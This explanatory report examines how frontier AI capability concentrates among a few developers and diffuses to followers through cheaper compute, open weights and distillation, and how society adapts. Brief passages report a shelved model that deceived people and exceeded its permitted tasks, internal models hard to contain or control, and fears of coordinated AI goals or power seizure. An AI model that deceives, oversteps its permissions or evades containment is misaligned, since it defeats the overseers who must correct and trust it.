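# Concentration and Diffusion of Advanced AI, and Whether Society Can Adapt in Time

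## What concentrates, what spreads and what has to adapt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds programs for tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as translating a letter, writing software or reading an X-ray. Since late 2022, most public attention has gone to large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and sell as chat assistants, coding tools and agents that carry out work in many steps. Training the strongest models takes vast computing power, usually called compute, which only a few companies can afford, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The technology reaches everyone else later and at different times, including rival developers, ordinary firms, hospitals, schools and the ministries that write the rules. Economists and policy researchers study how fast each group catches up, who earns the money in the meantime,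 and whether laws and public services can adjust in time.

### A general-purpose technology

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving long after its invention and prompts further inventions. Standard examples are steam power, electricity, the computer and the internet, and many economists now add AI. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recall that factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned the factory floor around them and changed how they hired and trained workers, which took decades. Much of the benefit of a general-purpose technology therefore depends on people who had no part in inventing it.

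That has consequences for countries as well as firms. Brookings (2026), in a guide for a policy dialogue on AI and growth, draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who contrasts two routes to economic power, monopolising innovation in a leading industry and spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy. If Ding is right about the importance of spreading the technology, a country that did not build the best models could still end up economically stronger than one that did, provided enough of its engineers and managers can use good ones.

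### Making, releasing, adopting, adapting

A developer creates a new capability when one of its models does something no earlier model could. Frontier capability is what the most capable systems can do at a given time, whether or not they are on sale. The developer decides separately whether and how to release a model. It can sell access through a website, admit a few chosen customers first, or publish the model's trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model). Adoption begins when a person, firm, public body or country starts to use the technology regularly. A free product can be available on every phone the day it is released, but people still need time to change their habits and learn where it goes wrong, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor argue that availability is a poor guide to use.

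Researchers use the word "diffusion" for two different processes. Narayanan and Kapoor mean the social process by which adoption rises. Capability diffusion is a narrower term for the spread of the ability to build or run a system of a given capability from its first developer to others. A hospital that subscribes to a chat assistant has adopted AI but depends on its supplier for every answer. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines has acquired the capability itself. The ability to build can spread quickly too. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3.

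Adaptation means changes in society that reduce the harm from a given capability, or increase its benefit, without changing the capability or who has it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of road deaths. Pedestrian deaths in Britain rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, while cars stayed in use. Their framework divides adaptation to AI into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses a language model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that one of them will give away a password. The company can make staff names and addresses harder to find (avoidance). It can train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also plant misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in takes false information (remedy). Training the model to refuse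 the criminal's request would not be adaptation, because it changes the capability.

Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, gives an example, a measure and the typical obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | What measures it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowding onto the same ideas |
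| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of people working with and without the tool | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

People often mistake the first row for evidence about the last. A model that can pass the bar exam may still be of no use to a law firm, because a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

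### Four things that can concentrate

People often mean different things when they call AI "concentrated". The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* describes three. Development is concentrated if a few organisations produce most of the leading models, as measured by their shares of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. Supply of services is concentrated if few companies run the models and sell access to them. Control over use is concentrated if few people decide what the systems do. In the extreme case, a single government commands every major AI system. Income can also be concentrated, and Brookings asks whether the gains will reach firms and employees broadly or go to a few dominant companies and their shareholders.

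Any of these can change without the others. The only company that knows how to build a model can license it to hundreds of hosting firms, so supply spreads while development stays concentrated. A million small businesses can each direct AI as they please and still pay the same few suppliers. According to Brookings, competition regulators have warned that the makers of large models may tighten their hold on compute, cloud services, data and distribution, and that customers who find it costly to switch can do little about the price.

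In 2026, AI use has spread while the most capable models have become more concentrated. OpenAI counted more than a billion active users in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), and Google announced a billion monthly users for its Gemini assistant in August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. The two groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that both companies hold unreleased models far stronger than any they sell.

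One fear about advanced AI is that all the powerful systems might act together towards a goal that people do not share. The forum post concludes that this is less likely if billions of users are steering the systems towards different ends. But this reassurance applies only to systems that users can reach. Mills also describes a debate among staff over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did so, the developer, supplier and user of those models would be the same firm. Even with released models, users have only partial control, because the developer decides which requests the model refuses and can close an account.

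### Breadth and depth of use

Breadth is the share of possible users who use a technology at all, and depth is how much each user does with it. Economists call these the extensive and intensive margins. For example, two offices of ten people buy the same spreadsheet program. In the first, all ten open it for ten minutes a week to look up a phone number. In the second, two people run the accounts on it for ten hours a week each, and the other eight never use it. Breadth is 100% in the first office and 20% in the second, but depth is sixty times greater in the second, so the second office uses the program for twelve times as many hours. A figure such as "a billion users" measures breadth but not depth.

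Countries can rank differently on how widely they use AI and how deeply. In OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), which uses the company's own data, small rich countries such as Singapore and the Netherlands lead in the share of people who use ChatGPT, while Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam lead in how much reasoning each paying user requests. The second ranking covers only subscribers at $20 a month, and OpenAI concedes that people willing to pay that in a poor country are likely to be unusually keen users. How deeply a country or firm can use AI depends partly on what *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and make productive use of AI. This capacity rests on skills, management and administration, which do not come with the software.

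### The argument in four steps

The worry about concentration and slow adjustment depends on a chain of four factual claims. Different evidence would support or refute each one.

1. A few actors hold the most capable systems. This holds up if the same few companies keep leading on tests and others need years to match them. Rising costs point the same way, and Brookings cites a Stanford index in which the compute used to train notable models doubles every five months. It fails if many independent developers reach the same level within months and at a fraction of the cost. Public tests miss whatever each company holds back, so they can give only part of the answer.

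2. Use and benefit spread unevenly. Every new technology starts with a minority, so a single survey showing a gap proves little. The telling fact is whether gaps in breadth, depth, wages and profits widen or close over time. The OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, found in 2023–2024 data on firms that leaders were pulling ahead more than laggards were catching up, Brookings reports. The same guide contains evidence on the other side. In a field study of customer support, an AI tool raised productivity by 15% on average and helped novices much more than the best workers. If that pattern held across the economy, AI would narrow the differences between the people who have it.

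3. Institutions adjust more slowly than the technology changes. Dates can test this: when a capability appeared, and when the matching law, curriculum or approval took effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), software developers took up coding assistants widely within one to four years of release, whereas medical AI that matches human diagnosis in research often needs three to five more years for approval, integration and the training of doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, dispute the choice of clock. In their view benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and deployment itself has to wait for organisations and rules, so the pace of the laboratory matters much less. The argument is strong for hospitals and weaker for crime. A hospital waits for a regulator before it installs a diagnostic tool; a fraudster with a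 language model waits for nobody.

4. So, in the interval, society loses gains and leaves harms unmet. Supporting evidence would be losses that an earlier response would have prevented, and the ones that matter most are those nobody can reverse. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of mass job loss, which could bring an instability harder to repair than the first stages of automation would have been to manage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that speeds up its own development, adds that the costs of transition plausibly rise with the speed of change. On the other side, waiting sometimes protects people. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Some harms also yield to a late response. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge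 in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading, came in.

The concentration in the first step can reduce the harm in the fourth, because while only a few companies hold a dangerous capability, few people can misuse it and defenders have time to prepare. For this reason, Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier systems in stages. Narayanan disagrees, arguing that holding a technology back makes the shock more sudden when it does get out. Delay also keeps the benefits from people who would have used the technology well.

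### Two readings

Narayanan and Kapoor take the optimistic view that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, and that societies will have time to adapt their existing institutions. The pessimistic view is that AI capability compounds within a few years while legislation takes several. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies building the strongest systems, fears in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the result could be very fast growth with extreme inequality, or a surprise seizure of power by whoever controls those systems.

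The adoption figures are consistent with both fast and slow diffusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's record uptake suggests lower barriers to adoption than history would predict. The lack of an economy-wide effect could mean that integration is slow, or that AI is in the early, unproductive years that often precede a general-purpose technology's gains. Governments have to decide on rules before they know which is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that rules written for rapid deployment may come too early, while rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak.

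## Why the most capable systems are in few hands

A company that wants to build a frontier model has to pay for computing time, researchers and months of experiments before it has anything to sell. The few that can afford this earn revenue that helps pay for a larger model. Some also keep their strongest models to themselves.

### What a frontier model costs

The best-known cost is the final training run, the long computation that produces the finished model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the final run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. Its researchers scaled up from what they knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and estimated that the run took 246 million hours on the H100, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. They then priced those hours at the rental rate of about $2 each. A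 second method, which adds the price of electricity to the wear on purchased chips, gave the same total. But both methods use the same count of hours, which is uncertain because xAI's public statements were vague, so their agreement adds little confidence.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of final training runs for frontier models had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that costs rose about tenfold between GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and July 2026. That estimate may be too low, because leading developers have disclosed little about their training runs since early 2025.

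The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. Laboratories at the frontier have nobody to copy, so they have to spend money finding out which ideas fail.

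Researchers are also a large part of the cost. When Cottier and colleagues broke down the full cost of developing several models, researchers' pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49%, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. Few people have trained models on this scale, so companies bid against each other for them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, brought soup to top researchers in person and offered them enormous pay packages. Using press reports of Anthropic's own projections, Epoch AI estimated that the company's total costs for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Its revenue that year was $4.5 billion, so it depended on investors for the rest.

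### Why a high fixed cost favours large firms

Training is a fixed cost that the developer pays once, no matter how many customers it has. The average cost per customer is F/N + c, where F is the training cost, N is the number of customers and c is the cost of serving one. A $2 billion training run costs $20 per customer with 100 million customers and $2,000 per customer with 1 million.

Suppose two firms have each spent the $2 billion on training, serving a customer costs $40 a year, and a year's subscription sells for $240. The firm with 100 million customers has an average cost of $60 and earns $18 billion. The firm with 1 million customers has an average cost of $2,040 and loses $1.8 billion. The large firm can cut its price to $70 and still make a profit. At that price each customer contributes only $30 towards training, so a rival would need about 67 million customers to recover its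 $2 billion. The large firm can also put its profit into a better model, which brings in more customers.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two could. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) finds that the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, tends strongly toward natural monopoly. Adapting a finished model to a particular customer costs far less than training it, so one developer can serve lawyers, programmers and hospitals without paying to train a new model for each.

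The formula can leave room for more than one firm. At a price of $240, each firm in the example needs 10 million customers to break even, so a market of 100 million has room for ten. If training costs rise to $20 billion and the market stays the same size, there is room for only one. How many firms survive therefore depends on whether training costs grow faster than what customers are willing to spend.

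### Chips, data centres and the money to pay for them

A developer can't simply buy more compute when it needs it. Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading AI chips. The chips also need buildings, cooling and power. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

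OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent it instead, mostly from the large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of those companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Developers that rent avoid construction costs but still have to convince the owner of the hardware that they can pay.

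The largest technology companies are spending at a rate that few companies in any industry could match. Their capital expenditure passed $400 billion in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, which expected a further rise of 75% in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the reports of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and finds $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, with $720–740 billion planned for the year. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion that quarter went to its cloud division. Even so, the buildout is straining the companies that can best afford it. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month cash flow after investment fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion.

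Developers raise money against revenue they expect to earn later. In November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders agreed to much of it before sales took off in 2026. A year later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its prospectus for selling shares to the public, offered 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or $56–62 billion in all. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the company's commitments to future compute at about $800 billion. A newcomer with no customers would struggle to borrow on that scale.

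The leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and Musk's company 0.6 million. The rest of the world's AI compute runs systems such as social media recommendations, image generators and smaller language models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is growing faster than the world total. If the two began with 20% of the total and their compute grew a third faster than the total each year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and its own figures give a reason to doubt it, because the industry would have to keep increasing investment that is already close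 to $1 trillion a year.

### Where the computing power is

Most of the world's data centres are in two countries, but estimates of their exact share differ widely.

| What the source counts | United States | China | Together | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity, 2025 | not given separately | not given separately | 86% | Microsoft |
| Data-centre capacity, 2025 | 42% | about 21% | about 63% | Rystad Energy, in Axios |
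| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 82% | Epoch AI |

The 86% figure comes from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) and is based on IEA estimates for mid-2025, according to a Russian summary, InoSMI's *Разрыв особенно велик* (2026). The research firm Rystad Energy found much more capacity elsewhere, probably because it counted different facilities (Axios, 2026). Neither figure separates AI from other data centre work, such as storing email. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks AI chips specifically, using customs records and Chinese production figures, so it is the better guide to who can train a frontier model. It shows a much wider American lead.

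American export controls, which restrict what China can buy, account for part of that lead. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Smuggling makes up some of the difference. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

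### How many firms are near the frontier

Public tests do not show one firm pulling away, although that should have happened by now if the fixed-cost argument were the whole explanation. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek were all within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means winning about 54 votes in 100. The Next Web (2026) gives a slightly larger gap for the same month, 39 points between Anthropic's best model and one from the Chinese company ByteDance, which means winning about 56 votes in 100.

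Several firms survive partly because the market has grown even faster than training costs. While the cost of the most expensive training run rose about tenfold after 2023, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized sales rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). That left room for two large firms where there might have been only one. Google and Meta can pay for training from their advertising businesses. Scarcity also helps, because a leader that has run out of chips can't take every customer, however low its costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for the output of AI models is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it is growing only three- to fourfold.

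AI firms differ far more in revenue than in test scores. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. Tests in which people vote on short answers are a weak measure of performance on the long, difficult jobs businesses pay most for. The market looks like an oligopoly, in which a few large sellers compete hard and smaller firms follow close behind on cheaper work.

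### Models that stay inside the company

All of this applies only to models that outsiders can use. When a developer keeps a model for its own staff, nobody else can use it at any price.

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. The public did not wait long for a newer model, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*.

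Mills describes a more lasting gap. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI said that the strongest internal models were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence that such models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

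In response to Mills, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, while Anthropic said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Mills blames unreleased models for some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

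A laboratory can widen its lead by using a model internally if the model helps with research. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and its private model does half of its research work ten times as fast as people would. A year's research then takes 6.6 months, so the leader completes 1.8 years' worth in a year. The follower has only a weaker public model, which speeds up a quarter of its work by the same factor, so it completes 1.3 years' worth. After twelve months the lead has grown from six months of research to about a year. If the leader had released its model, both would have worked at the faster rate and the lead would have stayed at six months of research.

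The numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on what holds research back. If programmers are in short supply, AI agents help a great deal. If chips are in short supply, the agents have to wait to run experiments like everyone else, and Denain and Wu's figures show how much compute experiments already take. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month. This is one sign of rapid change, but it measures usage and is weak evidence of how much faster the researchers discover things. Anthropic is betting on the larger effect. According to Mowshowitz, its prospectus puts "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, at the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

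Withholding a model also slows followers directly. Denain and Wu list ways a follower learns from a leader, including publications, rumours, training on the stronger model's output, and studying how that model behaves. The last two are much harder when outsiders can't use the model.

Very few people decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's seven co-founders control a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Neither customers nor ordinary shareholders can require the company to release or withhold a model.

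### What works against concentration

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use has no sales from it to help cover the cost of training, and can lose customers to a rival. Anthropic's sales grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026, by 45% over the three months, which Mowshowitz links partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to OpenAI's strong new one. Rivals also sometimes supply each other. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI puts the price of the Anthropic deal at up to $15 billion a year. Such deals let companies that fall behind on models still profit from the race, and spare the leaders from having to build everything themselves.

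A government that wants its own AI supplier for security reasons can pay the fixed cost without ever recovering it from customers. China is the country most likely to do this on a large scale. The Next Web reports that the United States has 23 times as much private investment in AI as China but leads by less than three percentage points in model performance. That comparison leaves out Chinese state spending, so the true gap in investment is probably smaller. But China's progress doesn't depend on the state alone. Two of its developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Their prospectuses show that over a year MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai $216 million, each less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Repeating a result is much cheaper than reaching it first, and some followers also train on the outputs of stronger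 models. Access to chips may limit China more than money does. Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output of computing power will fall to about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

Prices for users have fallen steeply. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. This lets far more people use AI, including people in countries that will never train a frontier model. It helps would-be competitors less, because it lowers the cost of serving each customer (c) but not the fixed cost of training (F). If serving a customer becomes almost free, nearly all of the average cost is training, and the advantage of having more customers grows. Users also don't always benefit immediately. In the first months of 2026, the rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% as OpenAI and Anthropic bought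 up capacity.

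## How a capability reaches other developers

Any AI system that exists today will cost less to build next year, because chips are getting cheaper and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute. The company that first built the system benefits from the same savings and can spend them on a better model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use these two facts to explain how old capabilities can spread to many developers while only a few companies remain at the frontier.

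### Two effects of cheaper training

Training a model to a given level of capability gets cheaper each year because better chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. Training a program to classify photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

Cheaper training lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets a given budget buy better performance (the performance effect). OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did five years earlier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard test of general knowledge.

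Both effects can happen at once. Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion on training every year, a mid-sized firm $100 million and a university group $10 million, and training becomes ten times more efficient each year. The table shows what each developer's training would have cost at the efficiency of year 0.

| Developer | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
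| Mid-sized firm | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| University group | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |

A capability that costs $1 billion to train in year 0 reaches the mid-sized firm in year 1 and the university group in year 2. By then the leading company is training models that would have cost $100 billion in year 0. All three have improved, but the leading company is still a hundred times ahead of the university group.

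The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer learns of each improvement at the same time, and that no developer uses another's models. In practice, leaders' budgets are growing and some of their methods are secret, which widens the gap, while access to other developers' models narrows it.

How much the lead is worth depends on the task. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so extra compute soon stopped helping and smaller developers could catch up. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. In stock trading, a program that is only slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. A leader can also have a temporary monopoly if a useful ability appears only above a certain level of performance.

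### How long a smaller developer has to wait

Let C be the cost of a capability when a developer first reaches it, g the factor by which that cost falls each year, and B the budget of a later developer. After t years the capability costs C/g^t. The later developer can afford it when C/g^t equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If C is $1 billion and B is $10 million, ln(C/B) is ln(100), or about 4.6. When the cost falls threefold a year, the wait is 4.6/1.1, or about 4.2 years. When it falls tenfold a year, the wait is 4.6/2.3, or 2 years. At the tenfold rate, a developer with $1 million would wait 3 years, one year longer than a developer with $10 million.

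The wait gets longer if the leader's budget grows and the follower's does not. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5× a year, faster than the 2.4× that Cottier and colleagues found for 2016–2024. At 3.5× a year, if this year's frontier model costs $1 billion, next year's will cost $3.5 billion. With the cost of reaching a given capability falling tenfold a year, the developer with $10 million would match this year's model 2 years after it appears and next year's about 2.5 years after it appears.

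### How fast the cost is falling

The factor g combines improvements in hardware with improvements in software, meaning algorithms and training data. The hardware part is easier to measure. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, and found that a dollar bought about 49% more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. This estimate uses the chips' theoretical speed and purchase price. Developers who rent chips may do worse, since rents rose in early 2026.

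Estimates of software progress vary much more. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates from 3× to 60× a year. The 3× figure comes from data for 2012–2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

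The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at how quickly followers can match an existing capability, which is the rate that matters for diffusion. For each score level on an index of tests, it tracks the least compute any model had used to reach that level by each date. That minimum fell about 60× a year in a weighted average of the levels, and 16× a year at the median. MIRI expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×.

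These results are sensitive to which models are in the sample. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a fall of about 2× a year at one level of capability and nearly 30,000× at another. A critic replied that some of the starting models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had used far more compute than they needed, which made them easy to match with less. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and a Meta model cut the average to 44× but left the median at 16×. The critic added that newer models may have been trained for the tests. Still, the critic's own forecast implied a fall of about 13× over the next year, which is not far from that median.

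Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is an extreme case of an inefficient leader in Epoch AI's data. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores about the same on Epoch AI's index but used about 86 times less training compute, although the figure for Grok 4 is speculative. A fall of that size in under seven months would be roughly 3,000× over a year, which is implausible as a general rate.

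The next table combines three estimates of software improvement with the 1.49× improvement in hardware to show how long a developer would wait for a capability that first cost $1 billion.

| Software improvement a year | Combined fall in cost (g) | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (pretraining, up to 2023) | 4.5× | 18 months | 37 months |
| 10× (Epoch AI) | 15× | 10 months | 20 months |
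| 20× (MIRI) | 30× | 8 months | 16 months |

The uncertainty is wider than the table shows. Under Epoch AI's range of 2× to 50× for software, the developer with $10 million would wait anywhere from 13 months to more than 4 years.

Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large developers do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account, the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a small training run and 26 times more efficient in a run 30 times larger. If that is typical, the same discovery helps the leader more than the university group, and the small developer's g is below average. But the evidence comes from very small runs, and the paper extrapolates by five orders of magnitude to reach the size of real models.

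### Shortcuts

A follower rarely has to repeat everything the leader did, because much of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works. If a published paper or a newly hired researcher could save a follower enough experiments to cut its costs tenfold, the follower would reach the capability about 10 months sooner at g = 15. Even without details, knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to spend its money.

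Researchers take this knowledge with them when they change jobs. In 2023, a group left Meta and Google DeepMind to found the French company Mistral. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* calls the departures from Meta the "Mistral exodus". By September, Mistral had released a 7-billion-parameter model that came within two points of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Epoch AI's index.

Open weights are the fastest route, because the follower doesn't have to train the model. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing weights spreads a capability immediately and irreversibly, since nobody can recall the copies. For example, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. The follower still has to pay to run the model, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price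 of running a model at a given level of performance falls by about 5× to 10× a year.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and adapt the model but does not learn how to build a better one, so they still depend on the original developer for that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires.

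### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. The stronger model does the compute-heavy work of solving each problem once, and the developer can then reuse the solution. DistilBERT, an early example, was a smaller model that kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. The estimates of g above already include some distillation, so the compute it saves can't simply be added to them.

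Chinese developers use distillation widely. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although its documents do not tell companies to copy American models.

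Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. In a September 2026 advisory, US agencies publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the advisory named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

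People close to the dispute disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official said Washington sees it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each was close to one side. The documents show that distillation is common, but not that it closed the gap. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

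### How far behind the followers are

The follower lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in other developers' models. Most measurements of this lag compare the best open-weight models with the best closed models, which users can access only through the developer.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal or better score and the day an open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No open-weight model had beaten it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date.

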